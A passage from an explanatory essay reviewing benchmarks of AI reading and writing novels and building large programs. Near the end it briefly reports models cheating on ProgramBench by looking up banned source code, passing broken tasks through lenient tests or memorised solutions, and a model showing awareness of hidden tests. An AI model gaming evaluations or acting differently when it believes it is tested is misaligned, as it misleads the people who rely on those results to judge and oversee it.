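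SagaScale is good evidence about plot but much weaker evidence about interpretation. Du and colleagues wanted answers that nobody could dispute, so they had a model remove criticism and subjective readings from the source material before it wrote the questions. The closed-book control probably also removed many questions about famous turning points, since models could answer those from memory.

### The same question at different lengths

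Fiction.liveBench separates length from difficulty more cleanly. It uses stories from Fiction.live, a website for writing and sharing fiction. According to Epoch AI, the test has 36 questions about 30 stories, and answering them requires following the order of events, working out what characters think, and inferring what the text leaves unstated. Each story comes in several lengths, from the original down to nearly the shortest version that keeps the details needed for the answer, so the same question is asked at different lengths. The debate over whether agents have a half-life lacked this kind of comparison.

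The tests include texts as long as real novels. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*, o3 became the first model to score 100% at 128,000 tokens (about 96,000 words). Its score fell sharply at 192,000 tokens (roughly 144,000 words), which is close to the model's 200,000-token limit. A later article in The Decoder reports that the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 90% at 192,000 tokens.

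A perfect score on only 36 questions is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that gets such questions right 92% of the time still has about a 5% chance of answering all 36 correctly. The stories are also public, and no closed-book score is reported to show how many of the questions a model could answer without being given the text. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model must lose track of a story once it is as long as a novel.

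### Clues, motives and misleading questions

Ou and Lapata point out that a novel may spread the causes of an event, or the motives behind it, over hundreds of pages without ever stating the connection. Detective stories are useful for testing whether a reader can infer such connections, because they have a definite answer.

One such test, DetectiveQA, has 1,200 questions about detective novels that average more than 100,000 tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano each scored 62.5% on it. Their own system uses one agent to find clues and another to interpret them. A very small model scored 55.8% with this system, compared with 36.5% for the same kind of model reading directly. Better selection of evidence made up for some of the small model's weakness, though the novels may have been in the training data.

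*WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) tested models on two new mysteries written by professional authors. A model had to name the people involved in the crime and pick out the sentences that mattered most. In 31 of 37 usable runs on the second story, the models named exactly the same wrong group of people. The sentences they picked help to show how this happened. One sentence that cast suspicion on someone was selected 25 times, while the neighbouring sentence, which pointed to innocence, was never selected.

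That story has only 134 sentences, so its length can't explain the failure. The models apparently followed the author's false trail, as a mystery writer hopes readers will. Thousands of people have played the two stories as games, but Zou and Xu have not yet published the players' scores, so nobody can tell whether the models are worse than ordinary readers at solving the mysteries.

*PRELUDE* (2025) describes a test that does compare models with people. The model reads an invented account of a character's earlier life and judges whether it is consistent with the original novel. Since the account is new, the model cannot look up or remember the answer, although it may remember the novel. In 88% of cases the evidence comes from several parts of the book. The models trailed people by more than 15%, even with retrieval, extra training or commercial research agents. Judging whether a past fits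 a character is close to judging what drives that character, so the test is more relevant to Marcus's prediction than most questions about plot.

Another test, Long Context RELiC, is closer to literary criticism. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) lists it as 292 examples in which a model must search a complete work for evidence that supports a critic's interpretation. A student writing an essay does the same, but an ordinary reader could understand a novel well without being good at this kind of search.

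*The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) covers the most recent leading models. Eleven linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote 236 questions with ideal answers, and six of them marked the responses of 17 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One question quotes Othello's words about Desdemona, "Excellent wretch! Perdition catch my soul, But I do love thee", and asks how they demonstrate jealous suspicion. A good answer has to reject the question's assumption, because Othello says this before he suspects anything, and "wretch" was then a term of tenderness.

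Foster and colleagues found that even the strongest models had trouble with misleading assumptions, ambiguity and literary style, though they did relatively well at logic. These weaknesses would matter when reading a novel, where an unreliable narrator may mislead the reader for 300 pages. But the test consists of short questions rather than whole books, and it measures answers against an expert's, so a model could fall short and still notice everything most readers notice.

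### What "reliably" would require

A model with a high average score can still be unreliable over a set of questions. Suppose a model answers each question about a novel correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent. The chance that it answers 20 questions without a mistake is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54%. It would need to answer about 99.5% of questions correctly to have a 90% chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% on SagaScale, which would give it a chance of about 1%.

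People would often fail such a strict test too. NoCha's human readers were 97.4% accurate, which implies about a 59% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly. The judges of the bet would do better to compare a system with people who had read the same book.

Judges should also look at the results for each novel separately. Karpinska and colleagues found that models did much worse on speculative fiction with elaborate invented worlds, so a good average might combine nearly perfect answers about thrillers with poor ones about fantasy. They would also need to reword some questions and ask them again, since rewording alone may change a model's answer.

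### How close the tests come to the bet

In 2022 Marcus wanted a system to "show a real understanding of the material". The terms of the bet omit that phrase and require only what would be clear to ordinary people, who can judge this without agreeing on what understanding is.

NoCha comes closest to the bet in its books and questions, because ordinary readers wrote its claims about novels that were then new. However, the model only has to check an interpretation it is given, whereas under the bet it must produce one. SagaScale's questions are open-ended, and by 2025 the best model could answer most of them, but they are more about what happened than why. Of the tests here with a human comparison, *PRELUDE* comes nearest to testing an understanding of motive, and models were clearly behind people on it in 2025.

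None of these accuracy scores for whole novels comes from a leading model of late 2026. Models have improved quickly at other long tasks, so the 2025 scores probably understate what current models can do. A current model would probably answer nearly all straightforward questions about the plot of a new novel. Whether it can explain motives and conflicts as dependably as an ordinary reader is still uncertain.

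An inexpensive test could settle the matter. Publishers could lend 20 mainstream novels before publication, so that neither the books nor their reviews could be in the training data. For each novel, a few ordinary readers would write open-ended questions about what the characters want, why they quarrel and what they hide from one another. A second group would answer them, and the organisers would keep 20 questions per book whose answers nearly everyone agreed on. Some questions should contain a false assumption, like the one about Othello.

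A third group of readers and the AI system would answer the same questions. The system would have the full text but no internet access. It would also answer once with only the title and the publisher's description, to show how much it could guess. Judges would mark all the answers without knowing which came from people. With 400 questions, an accuracy of 97% would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, or more if the errors clustered in a few books. Karpinska and colleagues spent only $3,330 to create NoCha's 1,001 pairs.

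Marcus's prediction about novels would be wrong if the system matched the readers on nearly every novel and did badly when not given the text. His prediction would hold if the system matched them on plot but fell well behind on motives, because in 2022 he called going beyond the literal text "the key".

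## Controlled tests of writing at book length

Researchers can't mark a machine-written novel against a correct version, as they usually can with answers to questions about a novel. Instead, they test separately whether a system can write enough text, whether the story contradicts itself, and whether the book is good. Tests of length and consistency now go up to about 100,000 words, but the best-known experiment with human readers used passages of at most 450 words.

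### Producing the length

A model that can write a long text may still stop early. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for documents of up to 500 sections and sent each prompt five times to see how much the length varied. One prompt called for a story in 100 sections, or about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini wrote 959 words on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 176. LongWriter, a small model built for long outputs, averaged 6,320 words, with a standard deviation of nearly 2,900. No model completed a request for more than 50 sections. Some stopped after a few sections and ended with a line such as "I hope these sections are helpful." Others jumped from an early section straight to the last.

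These models are old now, but He and colleagues' fix is still informative. They took a small Qwen model that had averaged 445 words and left its network unchanged. Their software blocked the end-of-text token until the last section and made the next section's heading more likely once a section was long enough. The model then averaged 15,651 words, and a model judge rated its stories as highly as before. This suggests that its early stopping was mostly a tendency learned in training.

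Newer models come closer without such help. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked for complete 10,000-word stories in a single call. On the first attempt, GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target 74% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 21% of the time. For longer books, they used a simple harness that requested one chapter at a time, counted the words, and sent back any chapter that missed its target by more than 20%. With a target of 100,000 words, the length of a novel, finished stories averaged about 95,000 words from GPT-5.6 Luna and 108,000 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DeepSeek stories cost about $1.32 each.

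### How often stories contradict themselves

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied consistency in shorter fiction. They wrote 2,000 prompts asking for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and sorted the possible errors into five categories with 19 subtypes.

| Category | Kinds of error |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates, durations or simultaneous events; effects without causes; faulty causal logic; abandoned plot threads |
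| Characterisation | Characters who forget what they knew, know what they could not, or gain and lose skills |
| World-building | Breaches of the story's own rules, its social norms or its geography |
| Facts and details | Changes in appearance, names or quantities |
| Narrative style | Unexplained shifts in perspective, tone or style |

In one example, a hospital file gives a patient's name as Michael Johnson and his identity card gives it as Robert Wilson. To find such errors, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) reads the story once for each category and picks out passages that might conflict. It then compares them in pairs, and for each contradiction it quotes both passages and explains the problem. The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words.

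GPT-5 had the lowest error rate, at 0.11 errors per 10,000 words, or about one error in every 11 stories. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.31, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52, and the worst model, LongAlign-13B, had 3.7. GPT-4o had 0.71, but its stories averaged only 1,241 words, which left little room for contradictions. Factual and timeline errors were the most common. For each model, the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length.

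The position of the errors gives some idea of their cause. When a story contradicted its own geography, the two passages were on average 31% of the story apart, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. The gap was only about 5% for confusions of perspective. Li and colleagues also found that two Qwen3 models were 12% and 19% more uncertain about each next token in passages with errors than in the text as a whole. This fits the earlier argument that errors cluster at a few difficult points, and it suggests that a harness could first check the passages where the model was uncertain.

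The checker found only 550 of the 1,000 errors that Li and colleagues planted in 200 stories, so the true error rates are probably higher than the reported ones. About 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional writers of web novels read the same stories and found only 171 of the errors. But they earned $1 a story and finished all 200 in two days, so they spent less than five minutes on each if they worked eight-hour days. A careful editor would surely find more. Still, their result suggests that readers who are not looking for contradictions will miss many of them. Good novels also contain some, such as Dr Watson's war wound, which Conan Doyle put in the shoulder in one book and in the leg in the next.

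### Keeping track for 100,000 words

Wan and Chen wanted to know whether consistency gets worse as a story approaches the length of a novel. Their system, NSTAgent, is a harness that makes a language model keep written records about the story. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a premise and then a chapter outline, with a target length for each chapter. For books above 10,000 words it also writes a synopsis and divides the story into acts. After this stage the outline never changes.
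2. To write a chapter, the model receives the original request, the outline and the current record, but no earlier chapters. If it needs the exact wording of something, it can search the earlier text or reread up to three chapters.
3. The software checks the length of the draft. The model can also correct factual slips in this chapter or an earlier one.
4. The model updates the record once and goes on to the next chapter.

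The record has three parts. The first describes where each character is, what they want, know and own, their relationships, and their physical and emotional condition. Each new description completely replaces the old one. The second part lists past events that are not in the outline and might matter later. The third lists future requirements, such as a clue that needs an explanation or a confrontation the story has set up, and each stays on the list until a chapter deals with it. By the end of one 110,700-word story, the record held 17 characters, 153 past events and six open requirements, in about 18,500 words.

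This is close to the "persistent, stable, updatable" record that Marcus says language models lack, except that a language model writes it in ordinary sentences.

Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a rolling summary, in which the same model follows the same outline but rewrites a summary of the story so far after each chapter and uses it to write the next. They used 100 story prompts, or 50 for the longest books. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, looked for contradictions using an extended version of the *Lost in Stories* test.

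Consistency was hard to measure at this length. In an early trial, the judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words but only 9.3 in stories five times as long, apparently because it could not list every contradiction in a long text. Wan and Chen therefore had the judge read the whole story but report only contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words.

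| Target length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 words | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 words | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 words | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

With DeepSeek's model, NSTAgent had 39% fewer reported contradictions than the summary method at 100,000 words. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, it had 23% fewer at that length but no advantage at 10,000 words, where a summary can still hold most of what matters.

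One pair of stories shows how a summary can introduce an error. The plot concerns a videotape that affects only people born after 1990, so birth dates matter. In the summary version, a Dr Vale says early on that she was born in 1961. A later summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and near the end she says she was born on 6 February 1963. In NSTAgent's version, the record repeated her birth year correctly from chapter to chapter.

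But a record also preserves mistakes. In another story, NSTAgent called a character Bishop Armitage in the opening chapter and Bishop Haldane a few chapters later. The new name went into the record, and he was Haldane for the rest of the book. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, could search the earlier text to check such details, but it almost never did.

Wan and Chen also tested the system with parts removed, using DeepSeek's model at 20,000 words. The full system produced 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. Without the record it produced 9.4, and without the ability to search, reread and correct the text it produced 9.8, compared with 10.9 for the rolling summary. That ability therefore helped at least as much as the record, which weakens the case that a lasting record is indispensable.

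The figures in the table are unreliable counts of real errors. The judge found all 120 blatant contradictions that Wan and Chen planted, even when the conflicting statements were 100,000 words apart. However, it typically reported each one under about four headings, and it wrongly reported a contradiction of the type under test in 25% of the control passages, which had none. The counts also depend heavily on the judge. In *Lost in Stories*, GPT-5 had 0.11 errors per 10,000 words. On the nearest equivalent measure, with prompts from the same collection, GPT-5.6 Luna writing in a single call had 5.4. A later model is unlikely to be 50 times worse, so most of the gap probably comes from the judge and its instructions.

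Comparisons within the study are safer because both methods faced the same judge, prompts and outlines. Between 20,000 and 100,000 words, the rate of contradictions rose by only 4% to 8% with the rolling summary and fell slightly with NSTAgent, though Wan and Chen suspect that some of the fall comes from the difficulty of judging such long texts. Even at a steady rate, a longer book has more contradictions in total, but this is a much milder problem than the one in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, where models that answered directly got worse from turn to turn.

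### Can a language model tell whether a novel is good?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also graded the stories for writing quality. It gave NSTAgent's 100,000-word books an average of 9.2 out of 10, whichever model wrote them, and the rolling-summary versions 9.0 and 9.1. A much smaller model scored 4.8 on shorter stories, so the grades can separate weak writing from competent writing. That doesn't show that they can separate a competent novel from an excellent one, and no person graded the books for the study.

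Yang and Jin (2025), in *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, tested how closely language models' judgments of novels match those of human readers. They bought 600 novels published in 2024 or January 2025, too recent to be in the tested models' training data, and collected each book's average rating from the book-review site Goodreads. They had the models score 150 of the books and compared the models' rankings with the ranking by reader ratings.

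When GPT-4o read a whole book in one pass, its scores had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.055 with readers' ratings, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. If you picked two of the novels at random, GPT-4o would agree with Goodreads ratings about which was better about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scoring each chapter separately and averaging the results raised this to about 58%. A small model that Yang and Jin trained on 176,000 reader reviews of the other 450 books reached about 64%.

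The general models also tended to judge novels favourably. Readers gave the fantasy novel *Remedial Magic* an average of 2.9 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave it 3.5 for plot and 4.0 for characters. The models' scores varied between runs, even on settings meant to prevent this, so Yang and Jin averaged five runs.

The judges in this study were models from 2024, and newer ones may well be better. The comparison was also hard because published novels have already been through some selection and Goodreads averages tend to be close together. Goodreads ratings don't measure literary merit, either. The models' scores for plot and character generally matched readers' ratings better than their scores for prose did. Yang and Jin suggest this is because most published books are written about equally well, but the models may also have been poor judges of prose.

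More recently, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *SAGE*, tried to measure literary depth directly by having GPT-5-mini grade 100 short stories on how they treat culture and power, emotion, and philosophical questions. Fifty were canonical stories by writers such as Chekhov, Kafka and Woolf, 30 came from old pulp magazines such as *Weird Tales*, and 20 were written by language models. The canonical stories averaged 4.02 out of 5, the pulp stories 3.85 and the model stories 2.83. The model stories came closest to the canon on emotion, scoring 3.36 against 4.15, and fell much further behind on culture and philosophy. Wang and Zhou think that a model can learn emotional patterns from its training data, but that social criticism and philosophy require an author to take a position.

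There are good reasons to doubt this. The test found no statistically significant gap between canonical stories, such as Chekhov's, and pulp stories, such as those from *Weird Tales*, which makes it a poor guide to literary quality. Worse, GPT-5-mini gave almost the same average scores when it was given only a story's title and author. Wang and Zhou take this as a sign that the method is robust. For Chekhov, though, the model could have been repeating critics' opinions. Obscure machine-written stories have no critics, yet their average score without the text was also within 0.09 points of their usual one. That is hard to explain if the scores depended on the writing.

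Wang and Zhou report agreement above 94%, but this is between two evaluations by language models, with no literary critics involved. The 20 model-written stories came from a 2024 collection by versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama, so even a perfect evaluation of them would reveal little about the models of late 2026.

### A model trained on novels

Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, reject using language models to judge creative writing, arguing that the models cannot reliably tell good from bad. The team, who work at the company Pageshift Entertainment, used language models to summarise about 6,000 public-domain books at several levels, from scenes to chapters to the whole plot. They then trained their own fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, to work in the other direction, from a short request to a plan of the book, then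 to chapter plans, and finally to the original author's text.

For the main test, this model and several leading ones each wrote opening chapters for 360 story ideas. Zierstek and colleagues drew up seven criteria from narrative theory, such as whether a character responds to a blocked goal and whether an important question is still open at the end of the chapter. A language model extracted the relevant facts from each chapter, and fixed rules decided whether it passed. The method still relies on a model to read the chapters, but the model's task is narrower than judging whether the writing is good.

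The company's model beat GPT-5.5 on all seven criteria and Claude Opus 4.8 on four. It left a mystery open in 32% of its chapters, compared with less than 8% for each of the other two. Claude was better at keeping a character's goal active, making the opening situation clear and controlling the point of view. Zierstek and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers train assistants. An assistant learns to be honest, answer questions and clear up confusion, whereas a novelist often has to withhold information and write characters who lie.

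If they are right, much machine-written fiction is flat because of the later stages of training, not because the models learn by predicting text. Making a general assistant larger might then do little to improve its fiction. But the company tested its own product, using criteria it chose and prompts it wrote, and a dull chapter could still pass all seven tests.

Success with a first chapter also does not carry over to a book. Zierstek and colleagues let their model continue and scored how closely each chapter followed its own plan. The score fell from 73% for the first chapter to 65% for the second and 51% for the last one they evaluated. They call this insufficient for reliable book-length writing, a much more modest claim than their title makes.

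### What readers prefer when they don't know the author

The most direct way to find out whether people like a piece of writing is to ask them without revealing who wrote it. In a typical blind study, human writers and AI systems get the same brief, and readers choose the better of two unlabelled passages shown side by side in random order. The organisers also have to decide whether to ask experts or ordinary readers, because the two groups may disagree.

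Expert and lay readers disagreed in an experiment by Tuhin Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon (2025), *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*. Writers trained in graduate creative-writing programmes competed with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. When the AI systems were prompted with instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages. The odds ratio for the quality of the AI writing was 0.13, where 1 would mean no preference. Lay readers gave mixed verdicts.

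The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of individual authors. The experts reversed their verdict and now preferred the AI passages for quality (odds ratio 1.87) and, much more strongly, for faithfulness to the author's style (odds ratio 8.16). Lay readers shifted in the same direction.

This is much better evidence about quality than any score from a model judge, and it supports the idea that prompted assistants write less well than the underlying technology allows. The fine-tuned model had trained on everything the author had published, so the preference on style is less surprising than the preference on quality, which is harder to dismiss. But the human writers were also imitating someone else, so the result doesn't show that the AI can beat their own best work, let alone that of the prize-winning authors. The passages were also only 450 words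 long, less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. That is enough to show how well a writer handles sentences, but not whether a plot pays off or a character changes believably over 300 pages.

Running the same experiment with whole novels would be slow and expensive. At 250 words a minute, a novel of 100,000 words takes nearly seven hours to read, so comparing two takes more than 13. If five readers compared each of 50 pairs, they would need about 3,300 hours in total, which would cost about $83,000 at $25 an hour. Few academic projects can spend that much on readers, though it is well below the $1 million per task that Marcus and Brundage regard as a modest cost for building a system.

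### "Pulitzer-caliber"

The evidence at novel length therefore shows that a language model in a suitable harness can write a coherent story of 100,000 words, though some contradictions remain. The only evidence that such a book is good is a score of 9.2 out of 10 from a model judge. Human readers gave favourable verdicts only on short passages, and only after researchers had trained a model on the work of the author it was to imitate.

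The bet requires a Pulitzer-level novel, which has to stand out among the best books of its year, and no benchmark described here measures that. Counting contradictions can rule out careless books but can't identify outstanding ones. Thousands of forgettable thrillers meet criteria such as ending the first chapter on an open question. Even a judge that agreed perfectly with Goodreads would be predicting popularity. Sales of AI-written books depend on price and marketing as well as merit.

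Researchers also could not easily train a judge on past decisions, because there is only about one winner a year and the people who choose it disagree. The fiction jury nominates finalists and a separate board picks the winner. In 2012 the jury nominated three books, but none won a majority of the board, so it gave no fiction prize that year. The panel that settles the bet may face the same difficulty. Its members could reduce it by reading the AI's novel among recent finalists without knowing which was which, but they would still be relying on their own judgement.

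## Controlled tests of building large programs

Tests of programming depend less on taste than tests of fiction do, because anyone can run a program to see whether it works. But "bug-free", the word used in the bet between Marcus and Brundage, has several meanings among programmers.

### What "bug-free" can mean

By the weakest standard, a program is bug-free if nobody knows of a bug in it, so any program that nobody has used qualifies. A stricter standard is that the program passes a hidden test suite, meaning automatic checks that its author never saw. Most benchmarks use some version of this. Another possible standard is fewer defects per 1,000 lines than good human code has. The strictest is formal verification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets a precise written specification.

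Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* (2004) collects published defect rates for human-written software. The last column shows how many defects those rates imply for a program of the size in the bet.

| Released software | Defects per 1,000 lines | Defects in 10,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 1 to 25 | 10 to 250 |
| Microsoft applications | 0.5 | 5 |
| Projects using "cleanroom" methods, which aim to prevent defects instead of removing them later | 0.1 | 1 |

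These figures are decades old and leave out bugs that nobody found, but they suggest that most professional programmers would fail a literal test of "bug-free" at 10,000 lines. McConnell mentions one exception, the Space Shuttle software, which reached zero defects in 500,000 lines through formal methods, peer review and statistical testing. Few commercial projects could afford to work that way.

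A program can pass all its tests and still have bugs. Suppose a program passes 1,000 tests chosen at random from the ways people will use it. A program that fails on 0.3% of uses would have about a 5% chance of doing this, since 0.997<sup>1000</sup> is about 0.05. With 95% confidence, the tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%. A payroll program with that failure rate could pay 30 people in every 10,000 the wrong amount. The program would have to pass about three million such tests to rule out, with the same confidence, failure rates above one in a million.

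Real test suites give weaker assurance than this because they are rarely random samples of how a program is used. Programmers test the cases they think of, and many bugs occur in other cases.

### Writing a whole program

Benchmarks that ask for a complete program differ most in how much information they give the agent about it. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and several universities, gives a lot of detail. The researchers took 104 existing Python libraries, each between 300 and 120,000 lines long, and had annotators write a document for each one describing what it does. The agent starts with that document and an empty folder, and has to produce an installable library without further help. The researchers then run the original library's tests on the result. Only 32 of the libraries are longer than about 4,000 lines, so most are well below the size in the bet.

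Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, passing 40.2% of the tests on average and 25.1% for the 32 largest libraries. No model passed every test for more than five of the 104 libraries. *AI Benchmark Digest* (Doroshenko, 2026) later listed GLM-5.1 first, with 42.7% in April 2026. But that list covered only five models, so it is weak evidence of what the best agents could do even then.

Some of the failures had little to do with writing code. In 84.5% of its runs, GPT-5 never declared the work finished and often stopped to ask whether it should go on. The test had no user to answer, but the bet allows the system to talk with one. Other agents wrote sound code but packaged it incorrectly, so Python could not find its parts.

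The documents are also far more detailed than anything a non-expert would write. They average 18,800 tokens and describe every function the tests use. They also include the original library's architecture and module organisation, as *Repo0* (2026) points out, so the agent has to carry out a design that an expert has already made.

In *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a finished program that it can run but not read, along with the user documentation, and must write a new program that behaves the same way. The agent can choose any programming language and structure. The 200 programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg, with a median length of 8,635 lines, close to the figure in the bet. The agent gets up to six hours and no internet access. Hidden tests, typically 770 per program, then compare the new program's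 behaviour with the original's, and a task counts as solved only if every test passes.

When Yang and colleagues published the benchmark on 6 May 2026, none of the nine models they tested had solved a task. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. Six days later, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had become the first model to solve one of the tasks, which it did in C at one setting and in Python at another.

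Few of these failures came from running out of time, since the agents submitted their work voluntarily in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically issued only 17 commands and wrote nearly all of its code in a single edit, so it had little opportunity to find and fix mistakes. It might have scored higher by checking and revising its code more, even if it were no better at writing code.

ProgramBench is harder than the bet in one way, since the agent has to reproduce the behaviour of mature software that many people have worked on for years. But it is also easier in that the agent can try the original to find out what the program should do in any situation, whereas a person with an idea for a new program can't always say what it should do.

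A program with a perfect score could still have bugs. If 770 passed tests were a random sample of use, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.4%. The tests run about 80% of the original program's lines on average, so they may miss features that depend on the rest. The projects' own tests ran fewer lines, 57% on average.

Because the original programs are public, a model may have seen their source code in training. Yang and colleagues checked for this by requiring models to use a different programming language from the original. Scores fell for the two Claude Opus models but rose for all three GPT models, so copying from memory can't explain the results in general. Copying from the web was a more obvious problem. When the researchers allowed internet access but banned looking up the source code, a panel of model judges flagged cheating in 20% to 36% of tasks for the three stronger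 models tested. Because the judges often disagreed, the main test has no internet access. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* offers 50 new tasks of the same kind, with further controls against duplicate tests, cheating and unfair requirements.

### Starting from a page of plain language

The bet allows the user to be a non-expert. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026) is the benchmark closest to it in that respect. Each task describes a web application in less than a page of non-technical language. One example is "Zeeter", a site where people post short messages, follow one another and comment. An AI agent has up to five hours to build the application. Another agent then opens the finished site in a browser and clicks through 20 to 60 tests, such as signing up and posting a message. An application's score is the percentage of tests it passes.

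On 3 December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the benchmark with an average score of 83.5%. Each application cost about $22 and took 41 minutes. Scores have risen fast. Tran, Nashold and colleagues reported a best score of 58% in *Vibe Code Bench*, the conference paper on the benchmark. In June, Vals AI noted in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that no model had reached 20% six months earlier.

Scores on the same benchmark depend heavily on the definition of a pass. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.35%, when a test counted as passed if the application got through 90% of its steps. In November, Vals AI began to require every step and regraded the applications that the models had already built. Fable 5's score fell to 75.3%. The new grader also has a second model check every reported failure, which removes some false alarms, so the stricter rule alone must have lowered the score by more than the net 15 points.

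Vals AI also reports that no model consistently produces applications that pass every test. An average of 83.5% could mean that most applications are perfect and a few are useless, or that nearly all have a broken feature. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports both an average score and the share of applications that pass everything. The benchmark comes from Replit, whose customers build software by asking an agent for one feature after another. The benchmark's 17 web products are built through 241 such requests, about 14 each, and are graded only at the end. A build succeeds only if it passes all its test plans, which total 544 across the 17 products.

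The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. A gap like this is expected, because a fully working product must pass all 32 of its test plans. If failures were independent, a 98% pass rate would give a fully working product about 52% of the time. The best result, 65%, was somewhat better, which suggests that failures cluster in some builds.

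Over three releases of one model family, the share of flawless builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Because the measure is strict and the products are complete, this is some of the best evidence against the prediction that AI will keep failing at such tasks, although a 65% success rate is still well short of reliable.

### Repairing a program that already works

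Many of the high coding scores that companies announce come from a different kind of test. In SWE-bench and its successors, the agent receives an existing program and a request, usually to fix a bug or add a feature, and automatic tests check whether the change works. In Vals AI's June results, Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, a version whose tasks people had checked. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's own figure for the same model was 80.3%, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

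The existing program makes such tasks easier. Its developers have already decided how to store the data, handle errors and divide up the code. The agent can copy the style of nearby functions, and it can often run existing tests to see whether its change has broken anything.

The size of a code change matters less than one might expect. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes DeepSWE, a set of new problems that require about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. One is to extend how a small programming language selects items from a list. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of these problems, though it had only just solved the first task on ProgramBench. Part of that contrast comes from ProgramBench's rule that an attempt fails if it fails any one of hundreds of tests.

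Repair scores also have problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If that is right and Anthropic ran the full set, Fable 5's score of 80.3% must include passes on at least a third of the broken tasks. A model can pass a broken task because the tests are too lenient or because it remembers the published solution, and neither kind of pass is evidence of skill.

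Testing on private code reduces the risk that a model has memorised the answer. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on code that companies have never published, with tasks such as correcting bills, calculating taxes and moving customers to a new system. In September the best agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, succeeded in 38.8% of runs. There are only ten tasks, so replacing a few of them could have changed the result a lot. The tasks may also be harder than the public ones, since agents have to follow each company's rules. But the score is a good reason not to treat 95% on public repair tasks as a success rate for programming in general.

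### Which model took the test?

In mid-2026, testers sometimes had trouble telling which model they had tested. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic screened every request to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and AI engineering. Depending on the setup, Anthropic either refused a flagged request or had the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer it. In Claude Code, only a separate log recorded the switch to Opus 4.8.

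The effect on scores varied widely. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on Vals AI's main index by only 0.2 points, but cut its score on a test of graduate-level science from 93% to 56%. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did itself and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over.

ProgramBench was the extreme case, with a fallback rate of 100%. This may be because rebuilding a program from its finished form resembles reverse engineering, which attackers also do. A ProgramBench score for Fable 5 with the fallback switched on was therefore evidence about Opus 4.8, and a low score would not prove that Fable 5, the stronger model, could not build programs.

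### Code that passes but that nobody wants

A program can pass all its tests and still be hard to read, change or trust. In METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from large open-source projects and passed the projects' tests on 38% of them. METR reviewed passing solutions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. Typical problems were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code.

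In a larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review solutions by several later agents, from 2024 and 2025. After adjusting for how often maintainers also reject good human work, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism.

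Snorkel AI (2026) tries to score quality by counting what it calls "tasteful" solves. On open-ended tasks that involve designing and building a feature, Fable 5 produced a tasteful solve 45% of the time in July and GPT-5.5 24%. Snorkel AI also found far more signs in Fable 5's working that it was aware of being tested, such as references to hidden tests. If a model writes code to suit an expected grader, its code for customers may be different.

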